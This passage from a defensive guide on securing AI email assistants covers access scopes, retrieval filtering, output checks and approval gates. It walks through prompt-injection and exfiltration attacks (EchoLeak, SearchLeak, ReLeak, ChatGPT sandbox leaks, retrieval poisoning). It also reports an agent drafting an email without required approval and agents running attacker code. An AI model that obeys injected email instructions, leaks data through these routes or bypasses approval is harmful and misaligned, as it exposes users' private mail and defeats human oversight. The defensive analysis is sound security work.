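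Within that mailbox, the assistant usually needs to read only one conversation to answer the supplier. Gmail can enforce this limit for add-ons, small programs that run inside Gmail while the user has a message open. Google's *Scopes* describes one scope that gives access to the current message when the user interacts with the add-on, and another that gives temporary access to the current thread. Graph's mail permissions have no equivalent, so an assistant that needs the text of one email has to request permission to read every email.

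Developers can also give an add-on too much access by accident. Google's scripting service scans a program's code to determine which scopes it needs, and may assign the one that gives full control of the mailbox. Google tells developers to replace that scope with narrower ones before publishing an add-on.

The assistant should be able to take only the actions its task requires. Google's *Restricted scope verification* tells developers not to request full access to a user's mail for an application that only sends occasional messages. An assistant that answers suppliers also doesn't need to change mailbox settings. If it had permission to, a hostile email could make it create a filter that hides the real supplier's messages from the clerk.

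Neither provider's send permission limits who can receive the mail, so the assistant's software has to. Nylas recommends using ordinary code to check every address in the "to", "cc" and "bcc" fields against an allowlist of approved addresses or domains.

Access should also end when the task does. Gmail's add-on scopes come close to this, because the token that opens the current message expires soon. Most other connections last until someone removes them.

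The table below lists the minimum access needed for four tasks. The Gmail column is for an add-on and shortens the names of add-on scopes, which all begin with `gmail.addons`.

| Task | What it needs to read | What it needs to do | Gmail | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a message | The open message | Nothing further | `current.message.action` | `Mail.Read` |
| Draft a reply | The open thread and the order | Save one draft in that thread | `current.message.readonly`, `current.action.compose` | `Mail.ReadWrite` |
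| Reply within a thread | The open thread and the order | Send one message to the supplier's address on file | `current.message.readonly`, `gmail.send` | `Mail.Read`, `Mail.Send` |
| Forward a message | The message and attachments the clerk chose | Send one copy to a person the clerk named | `current.message.action`, `gmail.send` | `Mail.Read`, `Mail.Send` |

In almost every row, the provider grants broader rights than the task needs. With both providers, forwarding needs nearly the same rights as replying, although forwarding can send private mail to someone who has never seen it. Only the assistant's software can allow replying but block forwarding.

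Google's two descriptions of the add-on scope for drafting also differ. The add-on guide says that it allows new drafts and replies, while the main list of Gmail scopes says that it allows sending as well. A developer should plan as if the scope allows sending.

An assistant that works while the clerk is away can't use Gmail's add-on scopes, because they apply only while the clerk is using the add-on. It would need broader read access through `gmail.readonly`, which covers the whole archive, as well as permission to send.

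### Retrieval as an access decision

An assistant can have permission to read the whole email archive while the model receives only some of the messages. Retrieval selects these messages for each task, which determines both what an attacker can influence and what the assistant can leak. A planted email has no effect unless it is retrieved, and a competitor's price list can't appear in a reply to a supplier if the model never received it.

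Most retrieval systems use an embedding model, which converts each message into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The software converts the user's question the same way and selects the messages whose numbers are most similar. An attacker's message has to compete with genuine mail on the same subject, which seemed at first to offer some protection. In the first Morris II experiments, retrieval seldom selected the malicious email when it returned only a few messages.

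Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, tested that protection. They planted one malicious text for each of 100 questions in each of 11 standard document collections, the largest with 8.8 million documents. Without special preparation, the malicious text never appeared among the five results passed to the model. When they prepared the text to match the question, it appeared nearly every time in most collections, and usually more than 80% of the time in the hardest. Preparing a text for one question cost as little as $0.21 with a commercial embedding model. Collection size made no observable difference, so a large archive doesn't make the assistant less likely to retrieve a hostile email.

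The researchers then built an email assistant using one Enron employee's real mail and asked it ten common questions based on that mail. For each question, they added one malicious email to the mailbox. With their most effective preparation, retrieval selected that email in 98–100% of trials. The table shows the share of trials in which the assistant then did what the email was designed to cause.

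| Result | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing mail contained a phishing link | 84% | 74% |
| Outgoing mail contained text that could spread the attack | 18% | 64% |
| Assistant sent a phishing link to all contacts | 98% | 84% |
| Assistant ran the attacker's code | 2% | 22% |
| Group of cooperating agents ran the attacker's code | 80% | 36% |

These models are old by late 2026 standards, and newer ones may comply less often. The retrieval results are more likely to still apply because they don't depend on the model that writes the answer.

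The attack also depends on conditions that a stranger can't always arrange. The researchers knew the wording of each question in advance, but the assistant often rephrased the question before searching, and retrieval still selected the planted email. The attacker needs to know or guess the embedding model. Text prepared on one small model reached the top results only 10% of the time on an OpenAI model, while text prepared on OpenAI's model averaged 74% across the models tested. Chang and colleagues did not test systems that combine embeddings with keyword search or re-rank the results with another model, and they acknowledge that either could weaken the attack.

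Three defences at the retrieval stage failed in tests once the attacker adapted to them: rephrasing the question, filtering out unnatural text and hiding random words. All three leave the planted email among those the assistant can retrieve, alongside the genuine ones.

**A rule about which messages are eligible for retrieval** removes the planted email from the competition altogether. When the assistant answers the supplier, the software could search only messages that the supplier has already sent to the company or received from it:

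```
eligible = messages where
    (sender == supplier.address_on_file
        and sender_check == "passed")
    or (sender in accounts_department
        and supplier.address_on_file in recipients)

background = most_relevant(eligible, limit = 5)
```

A planted email from an unknown address is not eligible, even if it closely matches the question. The sender check guards against forged addresses. The second condition requires a sender in the clerk's own department because otherwise a stranger could make an email eligible by copying in the supplier. The limit of five is also consistent with the LLMail-Inject contest, where one model resisted attacks better when its input contained fewer emails.

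The rule also limits leaks. The supplier has already seen everything in these messages, so the reply can't reveal a competitor's prices from another conversation. The purchase order comes from the company's order system, through a lookup restricted to this supplier.

Ordinary code has to set the filter that determines which senders' emails are included before the search runs. If the model chooses the senders, a hostile email can influence that choice. Products that copy the mailbox into their own search index also need to apply the filter there and protect the index as strongly as the mailbox.

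Some questions need the whole archive. The clerk may ask, "Have we ever had trouble with this supplier?", and the answer could be in a colleague's email. The assistant can search more widely for that question if it shows the answer only to the clerk and starts afresh, without those messages, when it writes to the supplier. A reply to someone with no previous correspondence rarely needs such a search and should be based on that person's message and public information.

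### Drives, calendars, memory and code

Many assistants connect to more than email. Veryfront's *Microsoft Outlook*, the documentation for one commercial connector, lists the permissions the connector requests together: reading, changing and sending mail; reading and changing mail in shared mailboxes; reading and changing calendars; and continued access while the user is away. The connector separates tools that only read from those that make changes, so a developer can withhold the tools that make changes. But the access token still covers every permission on the list, even if the user wants only summaries.

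Connecting a drive also gives the assistant access to contracts, payroll files and anything else the clerk can open. Google Drive has a narrower scope that covers only files the application created or the user opened with it. This is enough for an assistant that attaches a delivery note the clerk has chosen. An assistant that searches the drive for "relevant documents" needs broader access, and the supplier's email may influence what it searches for.

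Calendars show who is meeting whom and when the finance director is away, which is useful to a fraudster planning an urgent payment request. They are also another source of untrusted content, because strangers can send invitations with text in the description. Google's calendar scopes for add-ons include separate ones for reading and editing what users have entered in an event. To propose a delivery date, the assistant probably needs only the times when the clerk is free or busy, which the software can supply without titles, guests or descriptions.

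**Long-term memory** lets an email affect the assistant after the clerk has deleted it. Some assistants save facts and preferences from one conversation to use in later ones. If a hostile email made the assistant save a false claim that the supplier had changed banks, the false account number could reappear in a summary months later, with no sign of where it came from. The research worm that Zha and Wang built relied on a similar weakness.

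The simplest protection is to save only what the clerk typed or confirmed. If the assistant must remember facts from incoming mail, the software should store each one with its source, treat it as untrusted and use it only for correspondence with the same sender. The assistant should never store bank details in its memory, because the company already keeps them in its payment records. The clerk also needs a way to see and delete what the assistant has saved.

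If an assistant can run code, an attack can damage the whole computer, not just the mailbox. In tests by Chang and colleagues, the attacker's code stole SSH keys, which are files used to log in to other computers. A single GPT-4o agent rarely ran the code, but a group of agents usually did. The researchers suggest that the agent running the code never saw the original email and trusted the code because it came from another agent. A model that rarely runs malicious code on its own may therefore run it more often when its developer divides the job among several agents.

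An assistant that answers suppliers doesn't need to run code, since ordinary software can compare two amounts. If a task does require code, such as analysing a spreadsheet, the code should run in a sandbox that contains only that spreadsheet and has no network connection or access tokens.

### Storing and withdrawing access

Anyone who steals a token can use the rights attached to it without having to fool the model. Access tokens usually expire quickly, but many products also hold a refresh token, which obtains new ones without asking the user again. On Microsoft's platform, software requests a refresh token through the `offline_access` scope. Microsoft's standard sign-in library includes this scope by default, so an assistant may have lasting access that its developer didn't deliberately choose.

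A summariser that runs only when the clerk clicks a button can work without a refresh token. Products that need one should encrypt it, keep a separate one for each user and exclude it from logs and from the model's input. A vendor can also use separate connections for reading and sending, so that a flaw in the summariser doesn't let an attacker send email. Google requires a security assessment for applications that store the most sensitive Gmail data on servers or transmit it, but the company should still ask how the vendor protects its tokens.

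**Uninstalling an assistant or cancelling the subscription may not end its access.** The clerk or an administrator should remove the application's permission in the Google or Microsoft account settings so it can't get new tokens. Tokens it already has may work until they expire. Removing permission also doesn't delete the vendor's copies of the mail, such as a search index or saved memory, so the company has to ask the vendor separately to delete them.

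Administrators can set limits that individual users can't. Microsoft's *Role Based Access Control for Applications in Exchange Online* explains how to restrict software with application access to a chosen group of mailboxes, such as those of the accounts department. The restriction has no effect if the software also has an unrestricted grant of the same permission in Entra, Microsoft's identity service, because the software gets the combined rights of both. The command for testing the restriction ignores permissions granted in Entra, so it can report that a mailbox is out of reach when the assistant can read it. Administrators need to remove the broad grant and then check both systems.

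Changes to these permissions take between 30 minutes and two hours to apply, and the delay can be longest for software in active use. An assistant that is sending harmful mail could therefore continue for up to two hours after an administrator restricts it. The assistant needs its own off switch that stops all tool calls immediately, without waiting for the change to take effect at the provider.

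Google Workspace administrators can also control which outside applications employees connect. A user's post on the forum of the automation company Make, *Gmail connections defaulting to google-restricted for a Google Workspace account*, describes a page in the administrator's console for marking an application as trusted and checking which Gmail scopes it may request. A company that approves assistants one at a time there can first compare each assistant's scopes with the table of minimum rights.

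### Misuse of the rights that remain

Even with every limit applied, the assistant can read one thread and one order, and send one reply to the supplier's address on file. Text hidden in the supplier's email can still make the assistant write that the company has accepted the new bank details, promise payment tomorrow, or give the clerk a false summary.

The assistant needs these access rights to do its job, so software can't remove them. Nylas acknowledges that an allowlist can't detect a hostile message to an approved recipient. The tool-permission policy that Wu and colleagues tested also let many attacks through.

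A fraudster who has taken over the supplier's mail account is in an even stronger position. His message comes from the address on file, passes the sender check and may continue a genuine conversation. The assistant can therefore retrieve the supplier's past correspondence, and it will send its reply to the fraudster. Least privilege keeps him out of the rest of the mailbox, but the company still has to telephone the supplier before it changes the bank account number.

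## What must be checked before a reply, link or file leaves?

The software has to check what each message contains as well as who receives it, because limits on recipients don't help when a fraudster controls a supplier's mail account. This checking, called output filtering, covers replies, links, images, files and recipients before the software displays or sends anything.

Private data can leave in the reply itself, which goes to an outsider by design. It can also leave in hidden traffic, meaning the requests that software makes to other computers while it displays an answer, stores a file or runs code. The clerk can later find the reply in the sent folder, but not the hidden traffic. A read-only assistant can cause hidden traffic as easily as one that sends mail.

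### Recipients, attachments and sensitive data

The software should check each message in the exact form it will send. If the model rewrites a draft after the check, the software must check it again. The best place for the check is the small program that holds the access token, because every message must pass through it to reach the mail provider.

Restricting replies to the sender gives limited protection, because an email can name a separate reply-to address and mail programs send replies there by default. An invoice could therefore show the supplier's usual address while the reply goes to somebody else. Replying to everyone adds anyone the sender copied in. A fraudster can also register a domain that differs from the supplier's by one letter, or by a letter from another alphabet that looks identical on screen. The software avoids these problems by comparing the reply's destination, character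 by character, with the address in the company's records. Internal addresses need one more check, because a single address may belong to a mailing list with hundreds of readers.

The model should choose attachments from a short list that the software has drawn up for the task. When the supplier asks for a copy of the order, the list contains only that order. The software also has to check what is inside the file. A spreadsheet can hold hidden columns, and a word-processor file can hold comments and deleted wording. A new PDF produced by the order system avoids both problems. The software can't inspect a password-protected file, so it should hold any message that contains one.

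Mail programs often add the earlier conversation below a reply. If the assistant copies in someone new, that person receives every message quoted there. An automatic reply should quote at most the message it answers.

Filters for sensitive data search the text for known formats and known secrets. Card numbers and many bank account numbers contain check digits, which the filter can use to rule out most random strings of digits. A company can also give the filter exact values to block, such as passwords or unpublished prices. These filters are more useful when the assistant's task is narrow. For example, the clerk's replies to suppliers never need to contain an account number, so the filter can block all account numbers, whoever they belong to.

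### A secret in other words

Suppose the assistant has read a competitor's quotation of £4.20 a box, while the supplier charges £4.70. Hidden text in the supplier's email makes the assistant mention the difference. The company's filter blocks the competitor's name, the figure 4.20 and the word "confidential", but it lets through a draft saying that another firm charges "a little over four pounds, about a tenth less than you". The supplier then learns roughly what its competitor charges. Blocking more keywords wouldn't solve the problem, because a language model can state the same fact in countless ways, or in another language.

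An origin check tests where the information in a draft came from, regardless of how the draft words it. A reply to a supplier fails the check if it includes a competitor's price that appears only in correspondence the supplier isn't entitled to read.

The strict form of this check, the reader check from information-flow control, holds the message if the model's input included the competitor's quotation. Rewording can't get round it, because the software never examines the wording. But the software also holds harmless drafts whenever retrieval has added anything beyond the supplier's own correspondence.

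A more permissive check runs on the finished draft. The software splits the draft into separate claims, and a second model searches the current thread or the order for support for each one.

| Sentence in the draft | Keyword filter | Claim-by-claim origin check |
|---|---|---|
| The amount agrees with our order. | Passes | Passes, because the order supports it |
| Another firm charges about a tenth less. | Passes | Fails, because neither the thread nor the order supports it |
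| We will pay you on Friday. | Passes | Fails, unless the agreed terms say so |
| We have verified your new account. | Passes | Passes if the supplier's own email counts as support |

The claim-by-claim check can catch invented promises as well as leaks. But if it accepts anything in the current thread as support, a fraudster can get a false claim past it by writing that the company has already verified the account. The check should therefore require support from the company's own records, not the sender's statements, for anything the reply confirms or promises.

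The second model can also make mistakes, and an attacker may be able to fool it. It may miss a secret that the first model has encoded in invisible characters or odd word choices. The software can remove invisible characters from outgoing mail, as it does from incoming mail. A fixed template for routine confirmations leaves almost no room for encoded data.

In *EchoLeak*, a case study of the Copilot flaw, Reddy and Gujral (2025) recommend access control based on provenance (where data came from), along with stricter filtering of input and output.

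Estimates of how often assistants disclose private data in messages depend heavily on whether researchers count successful attempts or compromised applications. Very few single attempts succeeded in the LLMail-Inject contest, but every application that Wu and colleagues attacked eventually disclosed private mail. A low success rate per attempt offers little protection, because an attacker can easily send another email.

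Both studies measured deliberate attacks, so neither shows how often an assistant reveals a competitor's price to a supplier who wasn't trying to get it. That rate depends so much on what the assistant retrieves that a company would have to measure it on its own mail.

### How a web address carries data out

A web address can include extra text after the name of the page, and the server that receives the request can record all of it. If an assistant puts a sentence from the mailbox into the address of an image, the browser sends that sentence to the server when it tries to load the image, even if the image doesn't exist. A link can carry the same data, but normally sends it only when somebody clicks the link.

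Models usually format their answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images that the surrounding software turns into a web page. The vendor can remove outside addresses before displaying the answer and can set a content security policy, a list of domains from which the browser may load material. Microsoft 365 Copilot had both controls and a prompt injection detector when researchers extracted data from it in 2025. The same researchers and others did so again in 2026.

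The table gives the public record for these flaws. The score for EchoLeak comes from *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability catalogue of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The score for SearchLeak comes from Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), and Infosecurity Magazine reported the details of ReLeak. The scores use CVSS, a standard severity scale from 0 to 10.

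| Flaw | Identifier | Severity | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | CVE-2025-32711 | 9.3 | By 11 June 2025 |
| SearchLeak | CVE-2026-42824 | 6.5 | By 4 June 2026 |
| ReLeak, through images | CVE-2026-124115 | Not public | 15 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, through generated files | CVE-2026-124132 | Not public | 11 November 2026 |
| ReLeak, through the code sandbox | CVE-2026-78501 | 8.6 | 17 September 2026 |

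No criminal is known to have used any of these flaws. Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak had affected no customers, and it lists SearchLeak as unexploited. The researchers who found ReLeak knew of no affected customers. But a victim would have had trouble noticing an attack, because a browser request to a Microsoft domain looks ordinary in a company's network records.

### EchoLeak: a filter that missed a second way to write a link

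Aim Labs, then the research group of Aim Security, reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025, according to Willison. Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that it had fixed the flaw by the time EchoLeak became public in June.

The attack in Aim Labs' report began with one long email from an outside address. The email covered many workplace topics so that retrieval would select part of it for many questions. Microsoft's detector let the email through because the instructions in it appeared to be for the human recipient and never mentioned an AI.

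Copilot's link filter then removed outside links written in the usual Markdown form but missed a less common form that the display software also accepted. The same gap let an image through, so the attack no longer needed a click.

The content security policy stopped the browser from contacting the researchers' server directly, but it allowed images from Microsoft's own domains. A service on one of the Teams domains would fetch outside addresses on request, so the browser contacted Teams, and Teams passed the data on. The researchers had first found a similar relay in SharePoint, but that one required the victim to accept an invitation.

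The email also made Copilot omit it from the sources cited in the answer. In the clerk's case, nothing on screen would have pointed to a stranger's message. An assistant's software should therefore build the list of sources from its own record of what retrieval supplied, rather than have the model generate it.

Aim Labs calls the underlying fault an "LLM scope violation", in which an outside email causes the model to use the organisation's internal data. Such an email is hard to detect on arrival because it can look like ordinary instructions to an employee. The model's reply is easier to check, because a URL that contains internal data and leads outside the company fails an origin check however the model writes it.

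### SearchLeak: a check that ran too late

*SearchLeak*, published by the security company Varonis on 15 June 2026, describes an attack that started with a link to Copilot's search page on a genuine Microsoft domain. The link contained a search query that Copilot treated as an instruction, so clicking it in effect let the attacker type into Copilot. A filter that judges links only by their domain would not block it.

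By then Microsoft was wrapping Copilot's answers so that the browser would show any image code as harmless text. But Copilot displayed each answer while the model was still producing it and added the wrapping only at the end, after the browser had requested the image. A victim might have noticed an odd-looking answer, but only after the data had been sent.

The content security policy failed much as it had with EchoLeak. It allowed requests to Bing, whose image search fetches a picture from an address the user supplies. The browser sent its request to Bing, and Bing's servers then contacted the attacker's server, because the browser's policy didn't apply to them. Bing was already on the list of allowed domains that Aim Labs published with EchoLeak.

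In the demonstration, the attack stole the subject line of an email. That can be enough to break into another account, because some services put one-time login codes in subject lines. Varonis says the same method could reach calendars and files that Copilot had indexed.

Microsoft rated SearchLeak "critical" on its own scale, while its CVSS score of 6.5 counts as medium. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* attributes the lower score to the click that the attack needed. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports the score in the US National Vulnerability Database as 7.5, while The Next Web reports it as 6.5. The CVSS formula gives 7.5 for the same flaw if it needs no click, which may explain the difference. A company that ranks flaws by score alone could have given SearchLeak low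 priority, although it exposed everything the victim could search.

### ReLeak: three more ways out

On 3 December 2026 Cato AI Labs, formerly Aim Labs, published three more ways to get data out of Copilot, each starting with a single email. The victim didn't have to open the email, click anything or approve an action, but Copilot had to process the email during a normal request.

The detector failed again. According to TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, Copilot rejected a direct instruction but followed one that the email presented as a routine business requirement. Wu and colleagues similarly succeeded by disguising harmful actions as mailbox maintenance.

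In the image attack, Copilot again put private data into the address of a picture, and a trusted Microsoft service passed it on. Infosecurity Magazine says that service was Bing, while TechRadar says it was Teams. Researchers had already used both as relays. According to Punto Informatico's *ReLeak*, Microsoft received the reports between 29 July and 20 August, less than three months after the fix for SearchLeak. Microsoft seems to have blocked particular attacks without removing every relay from the list of allowed domains.

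In the second attack, Copilot created a document containing a web address with private data in it. When the file reached OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's background software processed it and contacted the address. The researchers reproduced this with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files. Punto Informatico notes that the attack worked even after the chat had ended. The browser's content security policy didn't block the request because it came from Microsoft's servers.

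The third attack used Copilot's code interpreter, which runs Python in a sandbox. Microsoft's documentation said the sandbox blocked outgoing network traffic. In practice, TechRadar explains, settings inside the sandbox routed programs' traffic through an intermediary, and code in the sandbox could remove those settings and connect directly to the internet.

Requiring approval to send email would not have stopped any of these attacks, because displaying a picture, saving a file and running code are different actions from sending a message. Copilot did not ask the victim before the data left.

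Cato's researchers concluded that Microsoft had made "too little progress" since EchoLeak. Cato sells security products, so it has an interest in saying so. The criticism is partly justified, since relays through trusted domains kept working after two rounds of fixes. But Microsoft closed all the reported routes before publication, and the file and code attacks used features that weren't involved in EchoLeak.

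### A shared service between sandboxes

A sandbox with no internet connection can still leak data if it shares a service with other sandboxes. On 8 September 2026, Check Point Research published a report on such a leak between ChatGPT accounts. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* explains how it worked.

ChatGPT runs code in containers, which are isolated environments on a shared computer system. Containers belonging to different accounts couldn't communicate directly, but OpenAI let them all reach one internal package service because they sometimes needed to install software packages. A container could attach notes to a package stored there, and a container from any other account could read them. The researchers could split larger amounts of data across several notes.

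To use this against someone, the attacker first had to get a prompt or shared conversation to the victim, with instructions for the victim's ChatGPT to look for further instructions in the package service. In the demonstration, while answering an ordinary question, ChatGPT looked up those further instructions, retrieved email through the victim's connected Gmail account and left it where the attacker's container could collect it.

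eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* reports that OpenAI has since decommissioned that instance of the service. The demonstration shows that having no direct internet connection isn't enough, because data can still leave through anything that one customer's code can write and another customer's code can read. It doesn't show that a stranger's email alone could have started the attack.

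The same research group had found a more direct leak earlier in the year. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026), published on 30 March, describes a hidden connection from ChatGPT's supposedly isolated code environment to the public internet. With one malicious prompt, an attacker could use this connection to send out the user's messages and uploaded files.

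### What the software must prevent

Displaying an answer should never cause a request to an outside server. An assistant that handles invoices doesn't need pictures from the web, so its software can leave all images out of answers. Links are more useful, and the software can show one if its complete address appears in a message the clerk is allowed to read, since an exact copy can't contain added data. It should display the full address and fetch nothing until the clerk clicks. An attacker could still supply several links and have the model choose between them, but that choice would reveal far less than a sentence copied from the mailbox.

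Drafts need the same protection. If the assistant saves a draft that contains an outside image, the clerk's mail program may load the image when the clerk opens the draft. The data would then leave before the clerk had decided whether to send anything. Saving drafts as plain text prevents this. Links in sent mail can also cause automatic requests, because some mail systems open them to check for malware. Automatic replies to suppliers should therefore contain no links, or only links from a fixed list.

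**Checks have to finish before display.** The software can hold the whole answer until the filter has run, which adds a short wait. If the vendor wants words to appear as the model produces them, it can show them as plain text and add formatting after the check. Varonis recommends treating streamed output as untrusted and cleaning it at the moment of display.

EchoLeak shows that the filter and the display software must also interpret the answer the same way. It is safest to convert the Markdown first and then check the resulting HTML. The filter should allow a short list of harmless elements, such as paragraphs and tables, and remove everything else, so that developers don't have to anticipate every way of writing a link.

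Allowed domains must not relay requests. Varonis advises companies to review every allowed domain that fetches user-supplied URLs. This is difficult for a vendor as large as Microsoft. The policy that Aim Labs published had more than two dozen entries, and several covered every subdomain of a large service. A team on one of those services could add an image search or a link preview and unintentionally create a new way for data to leave Copilot. A separate domain that serves only the assistant's own icons is much easier to keep safe.

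The software should remove external references from generated files before saving them to shared storage, where other programs may open them immediately. Those programs also shouldn't fetch addresses found inside files. Links in a document can be legitimate, so the vendor may prefer to keep them as ordinary text that nothing opens automatically.

**The computer that runs a code sandbox has to enforce the sandbox's isolation.** It should give the sandbox no network connection at all, so that code inside has no setting it could change to get online. It should also block access to the system that translates domain names into network addresses, because those lookups can carry data out. Developers can install packages in advance or provide a read-only copy of them. Each sandbox should serve one user and one task, and the software should delete it afterwards. Any file the code produces must pass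 the same checks as other generated files.

The vendor has to implement most of these controls. Aim Labs knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented EchoLeak. The clerk's company can still reduce the damage from the next flaw by limiting what the assistant indexes, as The Next Web suggests. If the product allows it, the company can also switch off file creation and code execution.

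## When must a person approve a reply, and when can it go out unattended?

Output filters can't catch every harmful reply, so the usual last safeguard is to have a person approve each one before it goes out. This works only if the assistant can't send a reply without that approval and the person notices when something is wrong.

### What makes an approval gate real

An approval gate is a point where software blocks an action until a person confirms it. Writing "ask the user before sending" in the system prompt doesn't create one, because the model still controls whether the question appears. The model may miss the instruction in a long task, or act on a claim in an email that the user has already agreed. With a real gate, the program that holds the access token sends nothing without a record of approval, and the model cannot create that record.

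Users can't always tell whether an assistant will ask before it acts. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Anthropic's Claude chatbot created an email draft without asking, even though it was set to "Needs approval". When the researchers asked why, Claude replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. An unwanted draft does little harm, but the only other settings were "Always allow" and "Blocked", so users had no way to make sure they were asked. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operated a remote browser, didn't let users approve or deny its actions, and it opened Gmail freely. These products may have changed since.

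An approval should cover one exact message. The software can freeze the finished message and compute a fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anything in the message changes. The clerk's approval then applies only to that fingerprint:

```
message  = freeze(to, cc, bcc, subject, text, attachments)
approval = ask_clerk(message)      # records fingerprint(message)

before sending:
    refuse if the approval is missing, already used or over 30 minutes old
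    refuse if fingerprint(message) != approval.fingerprint
    mark the approval as used, then send
```

The fingerprint has to include the contents of each attachment as well as its name, or the assistant could swap the file after the clerk has looked at it. If the clerk corrects a sentence, the software computes a new fingerprint and the clerk approves the corrected version. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) also recommends tying approval to the exact action and checking again if anything changes.

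The model must also be unable to press the approval button. An agent that controls the clerk's browser could press it, so the approval request should appear somewhere the agent can't reach, such as a separate window or the clerk's phone. A "yes" typed into the chat is weaker than a button because the model has to work out what the "yes" refers to.

Buttons that approve several things at once also weaken the approval step, because one click can approve messages that the user hasn't read. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* explains that Gemini Agent is designed to ask before it sends communications, but the page also describes a "Confirm all" button.

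### What the clerk needs to see

Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* (March 2026) showed that text in an email could alter Copilot's summary of it, which users may trust more than the email itself. An approval screen that shows only a model's summary of the exchange has the same weakness.

The clerk should see the final text exactly as the recipient will receive it, every address in full and every attachment in a form that opens. The screen should also show the original message and the sources that went into the reply. Ordinary software has to compile all of this from its own records. For the draft that hints at a competitor's price, the screen might look like this:

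```
To:           orders@supplier.example  (matches the address on file)
Cc and Bcc:   nobody
Attachments:  none
Text:         Thank you for your invoice. Another firm charges
              about a tenth less than you.
Sources:      1. This supplier's email of 9:14 today
              2. Order 2041
              3. Quotation from another supplier
                 WARNING: this recipient has not seen source 3
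Original:     [the supplier's email in full, with the invoice image]
```

A busy clerk might read past the second sentence of the draft. The warning beside the third source is harder to miss.

Hossain and colleagues tested how much this kind of information helps. In one of their examples, an agent that reconciles supplier invoices is allowed to send the external auditor only the summary totals. A hidden instruction in a vendor's note makes the agent copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is on the approved list and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

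The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful, and divided the volunteers among four approval screens.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
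| The same facts, with the relevant ones linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance, since the adjusted estimate ranges from 19.7 points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests, although half of the requests they saw were harmful. In an accounts department, where nearly every reply is legitimate, people would probably be less alert.

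The software behind the last screen tracks which data went into which file. It did better when the researchers let it block actions by itself, without any person involved. Harmful actions dropped from 52 to 6 in 120 runs with one small open model and from 58 to 7 with another, though each model completed four fewer legitimate tasks. It makes sense to run automatic checks like this first and ask the clerk about cases they can't settle.

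### How carefully do people review?

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's advice even when they have evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggestion they thought came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings dropped from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust the rest, and a clerk who has seen a hundred good email drafts has a similar reason to trust the next one.

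*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when an attacker has compromised the assistant itself. The researchers gave 303 people realistic tasks with AI agents, including one that managed email, and only 8.6% noticed the deception. Technical experts did worse than others in some scenarios, and general security notices often made people trust the agent more. The researchers conclude that a warning should interrupt the user's work and be easy to check.

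Approval fatigue is a separate problem: people get so many requests that they stop reading them. The largest set of figures comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's assistant for programmers. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. These rates alone are weak evidence of approval fatigue, because a perfectly careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless.

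A controlled test in the 2026 report is more informative. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work, and partway through each session the software replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a clerk would. Anthropic also published the test to support replacing these requests with an automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even so, the decline within a session is a strong warning for anyone planning to have a clerk approve replies all day.

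People who tire of approving every action may also turn the requests off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had set the agent to proceed without asking. In 31, the approval request showed a command without explaining what it would do.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, found that people click through familiar requests out of habit or under time pressure. An assistant therefore shouldn't treat a long run of approvals as permission to stop asking.

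Review works much better when people are responsible for the text and have a reason to read it. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, cites a study in which human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%, though reviewers found omissions hard to spot. Claude Code's users refused only 3% of individual permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans it proposed. A draft reply is probably closer to a plan or a medical note than to a computer command, so a clerk may read drafts more carefully than the testers read commands. Nobody seems to have measured how carefully people review draft replies to hostile email.

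However, careful reading takes time. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that doctors in live trials used few of the AI drafts written for their replies to patients, and edited nearly all of the ones they used before sending. In a study of 10,679 replies described in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*, doctors with access to drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying. Those drafts came from older models, but a company that expects careful approval of every reply shouldn't count on saving much time.

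### Every reply, or only some?

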